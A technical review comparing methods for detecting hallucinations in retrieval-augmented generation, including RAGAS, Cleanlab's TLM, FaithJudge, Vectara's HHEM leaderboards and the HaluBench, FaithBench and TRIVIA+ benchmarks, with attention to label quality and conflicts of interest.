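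The researchers write that every method used gpt-4o-mini, but they also list the switch to gpt-4o-mini as one of the changes that made RAGAS++. The unmodified RAGAS may therefore have run on its defaults at the time, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k and GPT-4. RAGAS++ is the only version that certainly used the same model as the judge.

Cleanlab's own entry is the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), a procedure that can run on any language model. It combines the model's own rating of the answer, the probabilities the model assigns, and a consistency check in which the model answers the same question several times. If most of its answers are "3" and the answer under test is "4", the score falls. This check is nearly the same as solving the problem again and comparing results, so it probably works best on questions with one short answer. Because TLM includes a form of direct judging, its lead over the plain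 judge may come mostly from the extra calls to the model.

### The data and the measure

The four datasets were FinanceBench, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA. The study counts incorrect answers, rather than ungrounded ones, as hallucinations. This makes little difference here because GPT-4o altered the bad answers to conflict with the evidence, so nearly every incorrect answer is also ungrounded. The same design hides the weakness of DeepEval's hallucination metric, since few of the bad answers merely add claims that the context neither supports nor contradicts.

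Cleanlab scored each method by AUROC, so RAGAS's results did not depend on the 0.5 cut-off that Ravi and colleagues had used. Tied scores still affect AUROC, and both the five-point judge and RAGAS on one-statement answers produce many of them. TLM's scores are finer-grained, which may explain part of its lead.

The researchers left out the other two HaluBench datasets, HaluEval and RAGTruth, after finding significant errors in their labels. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later supported their decision on RAGTruth. When annotators relabelled 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked hallucinated passages rose from 86 to 865. A grader that catches an unmarked hallucination is counted as raising a false alarm, so some of the false alarms in earlier tests on RAGTruth, such as those of the GPT-4 judge that Belyi and colleagues ran, may have been real hallucinations.

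But leaving out RAGTruth removed the only part of HaluBench with mistakes that models made naturally. Many of the remaining answers are too short for a decompose-and-verify method to split into separate claims.

### The results by dataset

Goh and colleagues plotted the results as curves and described them as follows.

| Dataset | Best | Next | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | TLM | self-evaluation | mostly little better than chance; RAGAS struggled most |
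| DROP | TLM | RAGAS++ and self-evaluation | many less effective |
| PubMedQA | TLM | DeepEval's hallucination metric, RAGAS faithfulness and self-evaluation, all moderately effective | less effective |
| CovidQA | TLM | RAGAS faithfulness | far behind |

CovidQA questions ask for facts that a scientific article states outright, such as how similar two viral genomes are. RAGAS suits these questions because it turns the answer into a statement and checks whether the article supports it. FinanceBench questions are harder. One asks for Kraft Heinz's net working capital in 2015 and supplies a balance sheet as context, so the grader has to find the right rows in a long table and subtract one total from another. A judge that writes out its reasoning can do the subtraction before giving its rating, whereas the RAGAS checking prompt asks only for a brief explanation of whether the context supports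 the figure. The researchers concluded that RAGAS faithfulness was moderately effective for simple, search-like questions but not for more complex ones.

The CovidQA result is the opposite of the one on HaluBench, where GPT-4o as a direct judge did far better than RAGAS. GPT-4o is a stronger model than gpt-4o-mini, and the prompts also differed. Ravi and colleagues asked whether the document supported the answer, while Goh and colleagues asked how confident the judge was in it. With the second prompt, a small model might rate a plausible answer highly without checking the article, but this is a guess because neither study varied the prompt. Direct judging methods evidently differ quite a lot in quality, since G-Eval also judges whole answers and ran on the same model, yet was less consistent than self-evaluation.

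### Answers that got no score

RAGAS often returned an error instead of a score. The table gives the share of answers for which this happened. The last column shows RAGAS's accuracy on HaluBench, as listed by Patronus AI.

| Dataset | RAGAS, no score | RAGAS++, no score | RAGAS accuracy on HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 83.5% | 0.0% | 59.5% |
| DROP | 58.9% | 0.1% | 59.6% |
| CovidQA | 21.2% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
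| RAGTruth | 0.7% | 0.0% | 75.8% |
| PubMedQA | 0.1% | 0.0% | 67.7% |

The usual error message was "No statements were generated from the answer." RAGAS's code looked for sentences before it made statements, and it found none in answers such as "$2850.00" that don't end in a full stop. Without statements, it couldn't calculate faithfulness, because the formula divides by the number of statements. RAGAS++ added a full stop to these answers, which reduced the failures, but it also changed the model, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the full stop.

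If a developer ignored the missing scores on FinanceBench, the average faithfulness score would cover only about one answer in six. These answers would not be a random sample, because answers in full sentences were more likely to get a score. Goh and colleagues use dotted lines in their charts to mark methods with missing scores, but they do not explain how they handled those scores when calculating the AUROC.

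RAGAS's two lowest scores on HaluBench are on FinanceBench and DROP, the two datasets with the most blanks. Missing scores may have contributed to these results, but Ravi and colleagues do not report any blanks. If RAGAS had failed as often in their test and they had counted every blank as an error, its accuracy could not have been above 16.5% on FinanceBench or 41.1% on DROP. The published figures are close to 60% on both, which rules out that explanation.

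They might instead have counted blanks as passes. A simple program could easily do this, because a blank is not below 0.5. About half of those passes would have been right, since half of the answers were faithful. At Cleanlab's failure rate, RAGAS's accuracy could then have been at most about 58% on FinanceBench and 71% on DROP. The reported DROP figure is within that limit, but the FinanceBench figure is slightly above it, so RAGAS probably failed less often in that test than in Cleanlab's, if it failed at all.

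The difficulty of these two datasets would explain much of the pattern even if there were no blanks. The GPT-3.5 judge also did poorly on them in HaluBench, although it had no splitting step. FinanceBench provides more direct evidence, because RAGAS++ scored every answer there and this "hardly increased overall performance", according to Goh and colleagues. The blanks may have hurt RAGAS more on DROP, where the repaired metrics ranked just behind TLM.

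### Why answer relevancy missed the errors

Answer relevancy was mostly ineffective at detecting wrong answers, which surprised the researchers because developers often use it to assess a model's answers. The result is almost inevitable given the formula, because a wrong answer that stays on topic scores about the same as a right one. If right and wrong answers always scored the same, the AUROC would be 0.5.

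The score is even less useful when the answer is a bare number. From "$2850.00" alone, the model can only generate a generic question about a price or amount, and changing a digit would not alter that question. The score then depends on how much of the original question the answer repeats.

HaluBench is an especially hard test for this metric because GPT-4o was told to keep each altered answer looking valid. A chatbot that changed the subject would get a low relevancy score, but Goh and colleagues argue that modern models seldom do this and that their wrong answers usually address the question.

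### The follow-up with trained graders

Cleanlab published a second benchmark, *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, in April 2025. Ashish Sardana wrote it with Jonas Mueller, who had also worked on the 2024 study. They compared a direct judge and TLM, both on gpt-4o-mini, with three trained graders:

- Prometheus 2, a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model that rates answers from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. Sardana and Mueller adjusted the rubric slightly for each dataset.
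- Lynx 70B, the grader that Ravi and colleagues built.
- HHEM 2.1, Vectara's classifier. It did better when the researchers put the question next to the context instead of giving it the context alone.

This test did not include RAGAS. It used the same four HaluBench datasets and two new ones, FinQA and ELI5. FinQA contains GPT-4o's answers to difficult questions about financial reports. ELI5 contains models' plain-language explanations of complicated subjects. Its annotators marked an answer incorrect for factual errors, misleading simplifications or claims that the context didn't support.

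| Dataset | Most effective | Where methods struggled |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | TLM and the direct judge | almost all beat chance |
| ELI5 | Prometheus and TLM | none detected errors very well |
| FinanceBench | TLM and the direct judge | the trained graders did less well |
| PubMedQA | Prometheus and TLM | the best two were very effective |
| CovidQA | TLM, then Prometheus and the direct judge | the best three were reliable |
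| DROP | TLM, then the direct judge | no other method was very useful |

The direct judge did best on the three datasets that most often require calculation or comparison. Prometheus did best on medical abstracts and explanations, where the main task is comparing two passages of text. Sardana and Mueller suggest that the trained graders were worse at interpreting the financial questions than gpt-4o-mini was. If so, the gap should widen as general models improve, because a developer can switch a direct judge to a new model in a day, whereas someone has to retrain Prometheus.

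The 2024 direct judge trailed far behind RAGAS on CovidQA, but the later one was among the top three. Both direct judges ran on gpt-4o-mini. RAGAS might still have beaten the later judge, but the researchers' favorable description of it suggests that the weak result in 2024 was partly due to the particular judge used.

The researchers tested Lynx only on FinQA and ELI5. They say they left it out of the other four benchmarks because it had been trained on those datasets. That is correct for three of them but not for FinanceBench, since Ravi and colleagues list RAGTruth as the fourth source of training data. Lynx's overall average therefore covers only two datasets, both difficult, and is not comparable with the other methods' six-dataset averages.

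### How far Cleanlab's interest matters

TLM was first or joint first on nearly every dataset in both benchmarks. It is Cleanlab's own service, which developers use with an API key from the company, and the version for RAG systems is called TrustworthyRAG. Cleanlab chose the data, and short questions with one right answer suit TLM because it answers the question again. In the tests described here, nobody without a stake in TLM has repeated the comparison.

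SelfCheckGPT is an older method that relies only on consistency between repeated answers. In an independent test, Yu and colleagues adapted it to compare answers given the same context, and it caught only 14.3% of the hallucinated answers in the relabelled RAGTruth data. TLM also uses other signals, so this doesn't refute Cleanlab's results, but it gives reason to doubt that Cleanlab's results would carry over to long answers.

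The comparison between RAGAS and self-evaluation is more trustworthy because Cleanlab sells neither. The researchers also fixed RAGAS before testing it and reported the dataset on which RAGAS beat the direct judge.

### Independent tests on a single model

Yu and colleagues compared a decompose-and-verify pipeline with one direct prompt, both on GPT-4o mini. The pipeline splits the answer into claims, checks each one against overlapping stretches of 25 sentences, then checks it again against the whole context. Unlike RAGAS, it does not average the results. One unsupported claim is enough to flag the answer. These are the results on the 408 relabelled RAGTruth answers:

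| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, GPT-4o mini | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| Pipeline, GPT-4o mini | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| Pipeline, GLM-4.7 | 0.808 | 0.983 | 0.887 |

Splitting raised F1 by about 7% over the direct prompt, mainly by catching more hallucinations. The 83% improvement that the researchers advertise is relative to a commercial detector that scored 0.424. The direct prompt also had to mark the hallucinated passages, which may have made the task harder than giving only a verdict. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GLM-4.7 raised F1 by more than twice as much as splitting did. On a larger relabelled set, however, the same replacement lowered F1 from 0.845 to 0.795 because GLM-4.7 produced more false alarms.

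Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, made a more tightly controlled comparison. Each model judged whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. It judged the same answers both by splitting them into claims and by considering them whole, using a single call per answer each way. The table gives accuracy on 400 answers per dataset, with the splitting judge first and the whole-answer judge second.

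| Judge model | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 97.5 / 97.0 | 77.8 / 85.0 | 97.5 / 99.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 / 94.5 | 71.5 / 81.0 | 96.3 / 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 / 96.8 | 56.5 / 72.0 | 92.8 / 99.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 / 93.0 | 55.0 / 69.8 | 95.3 / 99.3 |

The whole-answer judge looks better on two of the three datasets, but the bad answers in those two were incomplete rather than false. Zhang made them by keeping half of the reference's content, so an answer could be labelled "partly supported" even if every claim in it was true. Splitting an answer into claims doesn't identify what it omits. TruthfulQA is closer to a groundedness test because its bad answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference. The splitting judge did slightly better on it with all four models, though the difference was statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6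 and Gemini Flash Lite. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, treating omissions more leniently. Judged against those labels, the splitting judge got one or two more answers right than the whole-answer judge with each of the three models tested.

RAGAS has also done reasonably well on small open models. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports average AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 for RAGAS on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, about ten points above SelfCheckGPT on the same models. The paper does not compare RAGAS with a plain direct judge. Its figures are surprisingly high, since RAGAS reached 0.74 on Llama 2 7B but only 0.62 on GPT-3.5, a stronger model, in an earlier test on RAGBench's version of HotpotQA.

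The most recent direct test of the RAGAS package, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), ran RAGAS 0.4.3 and a direct judge on Claude Haiku 4.5. The questions had three parts, and the supplied material often covered only one or two, so a good answer had to acknowledge what was missing. The judge agreed with Mohammadi's own labels on 19 of 20 answers, and RAGAS agreed on 15.

RAGAS caught those 15 by flagging all 20 answers, including the five clean ones. Mohammadi counted any faithfulness score below 1 as a hallucination, and every answer scored below 1. No other cut-off would have separated the clean answers from the hallucinated ones. RAGAS marked advice, sums based on the supplied figures, and sentences such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the context did not state them.

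With 20 answers, a lead of four could be luck. Mohammadi wrote the labels and the judge's instructions, which were tailored to this task, while RAGAS used its standard prompts. But how faithfulness works explains the failure, and the same problem would affect any chatbot that is supposed to say when it lacks information. If the museum's chatbot replied, "The café is on the ground floor, but I don't have its lunch hours", RAGAS could treat the second half as a separate statement, find nothing in the web page to support it, and score an honest answer at 0.5.

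## FaithBench and FaithJudge: subtle errors in summaries

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built *FaithBench*, a set of 750 summaries, mostly at Vectara, which makes the HHEM classifier. The errors in the summaries are the models' own, unlike most of the hallucinations in HaluBench. FaithBench covers only summarization, but a RAG system that condenses retrieved text into an answer can make the same kinds of mistakes.

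### Choosing and labelling the summaries

FaithBench uses summaries that Vectara had already collected from dozens of models for its public leaderboard. It covers ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and mostly takes the smallest current version because people use small models more. Some of the passages are meant to mislead the models. One puts two unrelated facts side by side: "Hourglass" is a song by the duo Disclosure, and *Hourglass* is James Taylor's fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o's summary wrongly put the song on Taylor's album.

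Because experts' time is expensive and software can already catch obvious hallucinations, the researchers looked for summaries on which existing detectors disagreed. The five detectors were two trained classifiers from Google (True-NLI and TrueTeacher), HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as direct judges. The researchers kept passages for which at least seven of the ten summaries were disputed, then removed noisy passages, which left 75.

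Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published on hallucination, marked every suspicious stretch of text and gave it one of three labels:

- Unwanted: it contradicts the passage, or adds something that neither the passage nor general knowledge supports.
- Benign: it is clearly absent from the passage, but common sense or general knowledge supports it and a reader would accept it.
- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

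A summary with no marked text counts as consistent. In one of the paper's benign examples, the passage reports that about 55% of University of Mississippi undergraduates come from the state, 23% of students are minorities, and international students come from 90 nations. The summary says the university "has a diverse student body". A yes/no verdict on this sentence depends mostly on the grader's rule. A judge told to fail any addition should fail it, because the passage never assesses diversity, while a judge told to accept whatever follows directly from the text could pass it. A reader who thinks 23% is low might call it wrong.

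The annotators found such cases hard too. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but works for more than two annotators. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0 (chance level). After they discussed their disagreements, it reached 0.75 for telling unwanted from consistent summaries, but only 0.58 to 0.68 for three-way splits that included the borderline labels.

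The choice of rule also changes how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third of the ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but ranks seventh if questionable and benign ones count as well.

### Why disputed cases lower every score

When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right. On a set containing only such summaries, their accuracies must average 50%, even if both are right 95% of the time elsewhere. With five detectors split three to two, the average is 60% at best and 40% at worst. A score near 50% on FaithBench therefore partly results from how the researchers chose the data, and doesn't mean a detector is useless on ordinary summaries.

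Detectors that weren't used in the selection are affected less, but they also score lower, since a summary that is hard for five detectors to judge is likely to be hard for a sixth. HHEM-2.1-Open was used in the selection, where it judged whole summaries. In a later test, its balanced accuracy was 52.6% when it judged the summaries whole and 66.7% when it checked them claim by claim. On three other datasets, checking claim by claim lowered its score by about three points on average, so much of its 14-point gain on FaithBench may come from no longer judging the summaries the way it did during selection.

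### RAGAS beats GPT-4o as a direct judge

Bao and colleagues then tested a range of graders against the human labels. They counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent. F1 in this section is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and consistent summaries. The two direct prompts are a 2023 prompt by Luo and colleagues, which Bao and colleagues call simple, and a step-by-step prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark.

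| Grader | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS on GPT-4o | 62.3% | 57.1 |
| o1-mini, direct, Luo prompt | 61.2% | 48.2 |
| TruLens on GPT-4o | 61.1% | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o, direct, Luo prompt | 56.2% | 39.9 |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa version) | 55.2% | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o, direct, FACTS prompt | 52.2% | 30.4 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% | 33.0 |
| Always "consistent" | 50% | about 25 |

RAGAS scored highest of all the methods tested, 6 to 10 points above direct judging with the same underlying model. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that RAGAS does poorly on hallucination tasks. The low F1 scores of the direct GPT-4o judges show that they passed nearly every summary. About two thirds of the summaries contained hallucinations by this count, and the judge with the FACTS prompt did little better than a program that always answers "consistent".

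But GPT-4o as a direct judge, unlike RAGAS, had helped to choose the disputed cases, so the selection lowered its score more than RAGAS's. A judge using a different model, o1-mini, scored only about a point below RAGAS.

An appendix reports how well the detectors identified which sentences were hallucinated. On this test, RAGAS fell to 50.0% and TruLens to 50.1%, which is chance, while most other detectors did slightly better than on whole summaries. The researchers suggest that the two packages may miss individual statements that need checking. Errors in matching statements to sentences may also have lowered the RAGAS score, because RAGAS rewrites sentences into new statements and the researchers treated any sentence it had not explicitly checked as consistent. If the matching was sound, RAGAS was flagging the right summaries for the wrong reasons, and a developer could not rely on its list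 of failed statements.

### The same comparison on four datasets

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison, again with Vectara, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They added three datasets that nobody had filtered for disagreement in this way: AggreFact (summaries by models older than ChatGPT), the summaries in RAGTruth, and TofuEval (summaries of meetings). They dropped FaithBench's benign and questionable summaries, about a fifth of the total, leaving only the clear cases.

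The first table below gives balanced accuracy and the second gives F1. MiniCheck is a family of graders trained on hallucinated examples written by GPT-4, and the version here has 7 billion parameters. HHEM-2.1-Open has 110 million parameters. The name o3-mini-high refers to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, set to reason at length.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
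|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B, by claim | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 60.1 | 71.2 |
| RAGAS prompt, GPT-4o | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 65.3 | 73.0 |
| RAGAS prompt, o3-mini-high | 77.3 | 74.6 | 69.2 | 67.4 | 72.1 |
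| Direct, FACTS prompt, GPT-4o | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| Direct, FACTS prompt, o3-mini-high | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Direct, Luo prompt, GPT-4o | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| Direct, Luo prompt, o3-mini-high | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |

The F1 scores of the same graders were:

| F1 | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
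| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.2 | 67.1 | 62.1 | 32.9 | 59.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, by claim | 69.7 | 56.1 | 61.2 | 63.7 | 62.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 80.4 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 70.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B, by claim | 70.1 | 62.9 | 78.4 | 58.0 | 67.3 |
| RAGAS prompt, GPT-4o | 70.3 | 63.7 | 76.7 | 59.0 | 67.4 |
| RAGAS prompt, o3-mini-high | 72.6 | 62.9 | 70.6 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Direct, FACTS prompt, GPT-4o | 78.8 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 56.2 | 71.9 |
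| Direct, FACTS prompt, o3-mini-high | 77.8 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 60.7 | 69.9 |
| Direct, Luo prompt, GPT-4o | 77.5 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 50.6 | 71.9 |
| Direct, Luo prompt, o3-mini-high | 80.9 | 80.6 | 73.7 | 49.8 | 71.2 |

On FaithBench, GPT-4o with the RAGAS prompt no longer has a clear lead. It scores between the two direct judges that also use GPT-4o, and its average over the four datasets is about four points below theirs. The FACTS prompt here was a different version from the one Bao and colleagues used. GPT-4o scored 65.9% with this version and 52.2% with theirs, though the easier labels must account for part of the difference.

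On TofuEval, o3-mini-high with two different methods and Qwen 2.5 72B with the RAGAS prompt all have the same balanced accuracy (69.2%) and F1 (70.6). This may be a copying error, so small differences in the TofuEval column deserve little weight.

HHEM's score on RAGTruth is disappointing given that Vectara trained the model partly on RAGTruth's training set. HHEM was also never among the best methods in Cleanlab's question-answering tests. MiniCheck 7B did much better than HHEM, averaging 79.4% outside FaithBench, compared with 80.2% and 82.4% for GPT-4o with the two direct prompts. A developer could therefore run a grader of nearly the same quality as GPT-4o on their own hardware.

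The comparison covers six underlying models, from small open ones to o3-mini-high. These are the average balanced accuracies over the four datasets:

| Underlying model | RAGAS prompt | Direct, FACTS prompt | Direct, Luo prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.4 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
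| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |

Splitting raised Llama 8B's score by more than nine points and lowered the scores of the two OpenAI models by about three to four. This could explain why RAGAS looked good in the earliest tests, which ran on GPT-3.5, and worse later. A weak model may need the task broken up, while a strong one can find the unsupported claim by itself and does worse when it no longer reads the whole text.

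However, Llama 3.3 70B did the splitting for every row of the RAGAS column, so the two small models had help from a much larger one. It used a splitting prompt adapted from MiniCheck's, and only the checking prompt came from RAGAS. The results are therefore better evidence about decompose-and-verify in general than about the RAGAS package.

Splitting summaries into claims seems to have produced more false alarms. On RAGTruth, where most summaries are grounded, GPT-4o's F1 with the RAGAS prompt is 12 points below its balanced accuracy. This kind of gap appears when a grader flags many good summaries. One failed claim may have been enough to flag a summary, but Tamber and colleagues don't describe how they combined the results for individual claims. The whole-summary judges were too lenient on FaithBench, so a stricter method would be at less of a disadvantage there.

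### FaithJudge: annotated summaries of the same passage

None of these methods got above 69% on FaithBench. Tamber and colleagues therefore gave a direct judge more to work with. Every FaithBench passage has ten summaries, so to grade one of them they put the other nine into the prompt along with the human annotations: the marked text, the related part of the passage and the label. They call this method FaithJudge. The table shows balanced accuracy and F1 on FaithBench, with the better of the two zero-shot direct prompts for comparison. (Zero-shot means without examples.)

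| Judge model | Best zero-shot judge | FaithJudge | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.4 / 39.0 | 71.9 / 66.6 | +18.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.3 / 44.3 | 73.2 / 73.0 | +14.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 / 49.7 | 60.8 / 61.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 / 58.4 | 77.5 / 77.8 | +10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 / 56.2 | 79.5 / 81.1 | +13.6 |
| o3-mini-high | 68.8 / 60.7 | 84.0 / 82.1 | +15.2 |

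Five of the six models gained more than ten points, more than any change of prompt or splitting method achieved for the stronger models. With o3-mini-high, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Adding more annotated examples made FaithJudge catch more hallucinations but also raise slightly more false alarms. Majority votes among three or four models did no better on FaithBench than o3-mini-high alone.

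Borderline cases remained hard for FaithJudge, which flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and passed 50. When the researchers let it answer "benign", it used that label correctly for only 10 of them. They now ask it only for a yes or a no.

FaithJudge can also be very strict. Tamber and colleagues show its verdict on Grok 3's summary of a news article about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant. FaithJudge flagged the summary for calling the chemical paraxylene "carcinogenic" where the article has "reportedly carcinogenic", which changes the meaning. It also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen". According to the article, the plant was slated for Xiamen and a backlash led the local government to relocate it. Many readers would accept that wording.

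Part of the gain probably comes from errors that several models share. If four models put the Disclosure song on James Taylor's album and a person has marked the error in three of the summaries, the judge only has to recognize it in the fourth. The examples also teach the judge the annotators' conventions, such as how much rounding to allow. A test with annotated examples from other passages would have separated these effects, but the paper doesn't report one. Randomly chosen examples helped judges little on TRIVIA+, a benchmark with long documents, which suggests that it matters whether the examples share a source with the text being judged.

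On RAGTruth, where other models' answers to the same task served as the examples, the gains with o3-mini-high were smaller:

| Task | Zero-shot, FACTS prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from structured data | 75.1 / 77.1 | 85.1 / 86.3 |
| Question answering | 81.6 / 76.9 | 85.4 / 83.4 |
| Summaries | 80.3 / 73.6 | 84.9 / 80.2 |

Balanced accuracy rose by only 3.8 points on question answering, the usual job of a RAG system. Yu and colleagues also relabelled part of RAGTruth and found that its annotators had missed many hallucinations. A judge that learns from those annotations may learn to pass the same errors, which would then count in the test as agreement with the annotators.

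The method needs people to annotate several answers for every source. This works for a leaderboard because its sources never change, so one round of annotation serves for every new model. A museum chatbot may retrieve a different set of pages for each visitor's question, and nobody will have annotated nine earlier answers based on those pages. The museum could still use FaithJudge for a fixed set of, say, 50 test questions that it reruns whenever it changes the chatbot. To catch bad answers before visitors read them, it would need a zero-shot judge, a trained grader or a decompose-and-verify method.

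### Vectara's two leaderboards

Vectara launched its hallucination leaderboard in 2023. Each model summarizes a fixed set of articles, and HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The original set had about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words, and by 2025 Vectara had ranked more than 130 models on it. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still used HHEM-2.1 in August 2025.

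Vectara kept HHEM and opened a second, smaller leaderboard that uses FaithJudge. In July 2025, its *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) listed 46 models, with o3-mini-high grading their responses on 72 FaithBench passages and 439 RAGTruth tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate at 6.3%. GPT-3.5 had 14.9% and GPT-4o 15.9%, a difference of five answers out of 511.

Those percentages depend heavily on the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models apply FaithJudge to the same answers by o3-mini-high. Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 29 hallucinated answers (6%), o3-mini-high counted 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick counted 94 (18%). The judges also graded answers by Gemini and Llama, and their rankings of the three models varied less. Llama came last under all three judges, while Gemini and o3-mini-high swapped places under one.

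The researchers also compared each leaderboard's ranking of the ten FaithBench models with the ranking from human labels. FaithJudge reversed 6 of the 45 pairs of models and the HHEM leaderboard reversed 16 (Kendall's tau of about 0.73 and 0.29, respectively). However, Bao and colleagues' published rankings of the same ten models imply only five reversals for the HHEM leaderboard. The two papers combined the annotators' labels differently and may have used different versions of the leaderboard, so FaithJudge's advantage in ranking models is less certain than its advantage in judging single summaries.

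In November 2025 Vectara rebuilt the main leaderboard because the top models' scores had become too close. The new set has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, including law, medicine and technical manuals. The prompt now includes an instruction not to infer anything, so a model that calls the University of Mississippi diverse is violating it. A commercial version of HHEM still grades the summaries. Hallucination rates rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while the newer and stronger Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%.

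Some reasoning models also did badly on the FaithJudge leaderboard, which uses a different grader, so a quirk of HHEM is a less likely explanation for their poor results. The reasoning model o4-mini, at its high setting, had a hallucination rate of 29.9%, twice that of GPT-3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, ranked second, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the high rates.

The latest documented update of the main leaderboard dates from May 2026. By then it used HHEM-2.3, according to dev.co. CodingFleet's (2026) copy of that month's results lists 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The update predates models released in the second half of the year.

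Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it stands to gain from a leaderboard that shows high error rates and uses its own grader. But its researchers have also published poor results for HHEM, including a balanced accuracy of 55.3% on FaithBench for the commercial version 2.1. Vectara keeps the new articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking HHEM-2.3's verdicts by hand.

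## TRIVIA+: long documents, judge prompts and unreliable labels

A RAG system that searches contracts or medical papers may give its model dozens of pages for one question. In May 2026, Wenbo Chen and colleagues at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University released TRIVIA+, a test set with contexts of up to 94,000 characters, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. It has 3,224 human-labeled answers, and any mistakes in them are the models' own. The median context has about 2,800 characters, roughly a page, and the average is 9,300.

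The researchers did not test RAGAS or any other decompose-and-verify method. Their results show how well direct judges handle long documents, but not whether RAGAS would do better or worse.

### How the researchers built TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues took questions and contexts from five existing datasets, including DROP and CovidQA. They first had a commercial model, unnamed for legal reasons, answer the questions. They kept those where its answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations there. Two open models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions. Overall, 35% of the answers were hallucinated, ranging from 18% for the commercial model to 43% for Mixtral.

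Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one contradicted or unmentioned claim. One example is an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg that is supported except for a casualty figure missing from the context. Supplementary remarks, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", do not count against an answer. RAGAS marked somewhat similar remarks as unsupported in Mohammadi's test.

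Two annotators labelled each sentence in about a third of the data, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. Three annotators labelled each sentence in the rest. Even at the end of training, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was 0.46. If three annotators are each right 77% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 87% of the time. Some of the final labels are therefore probably wrong, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

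### SelfCheckGPT and the other graders

The direct judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The researchers prompted it to reason step by step and then decide whether the article supported every part of the answer. A second, "few-shot" version of the prompt added three examples that the judge had previously got wrong. For a third version, they ran the few-shot prompt through Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on labelled answers from each dataset, except the small Dolly set.

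The other method, from *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), needs no source document. Like the consistency check in Cleanlab's TLM, it compares the answer with several new answers to the same question, on the idea that invented details will vary. In the version used here, a small classifier estimates the probability that a new answer contradicts a given sentence of the original. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that includes this version, computes the score as

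score = max over sentences j of (1/K) × Σ P(answer k contradicts sentence j)

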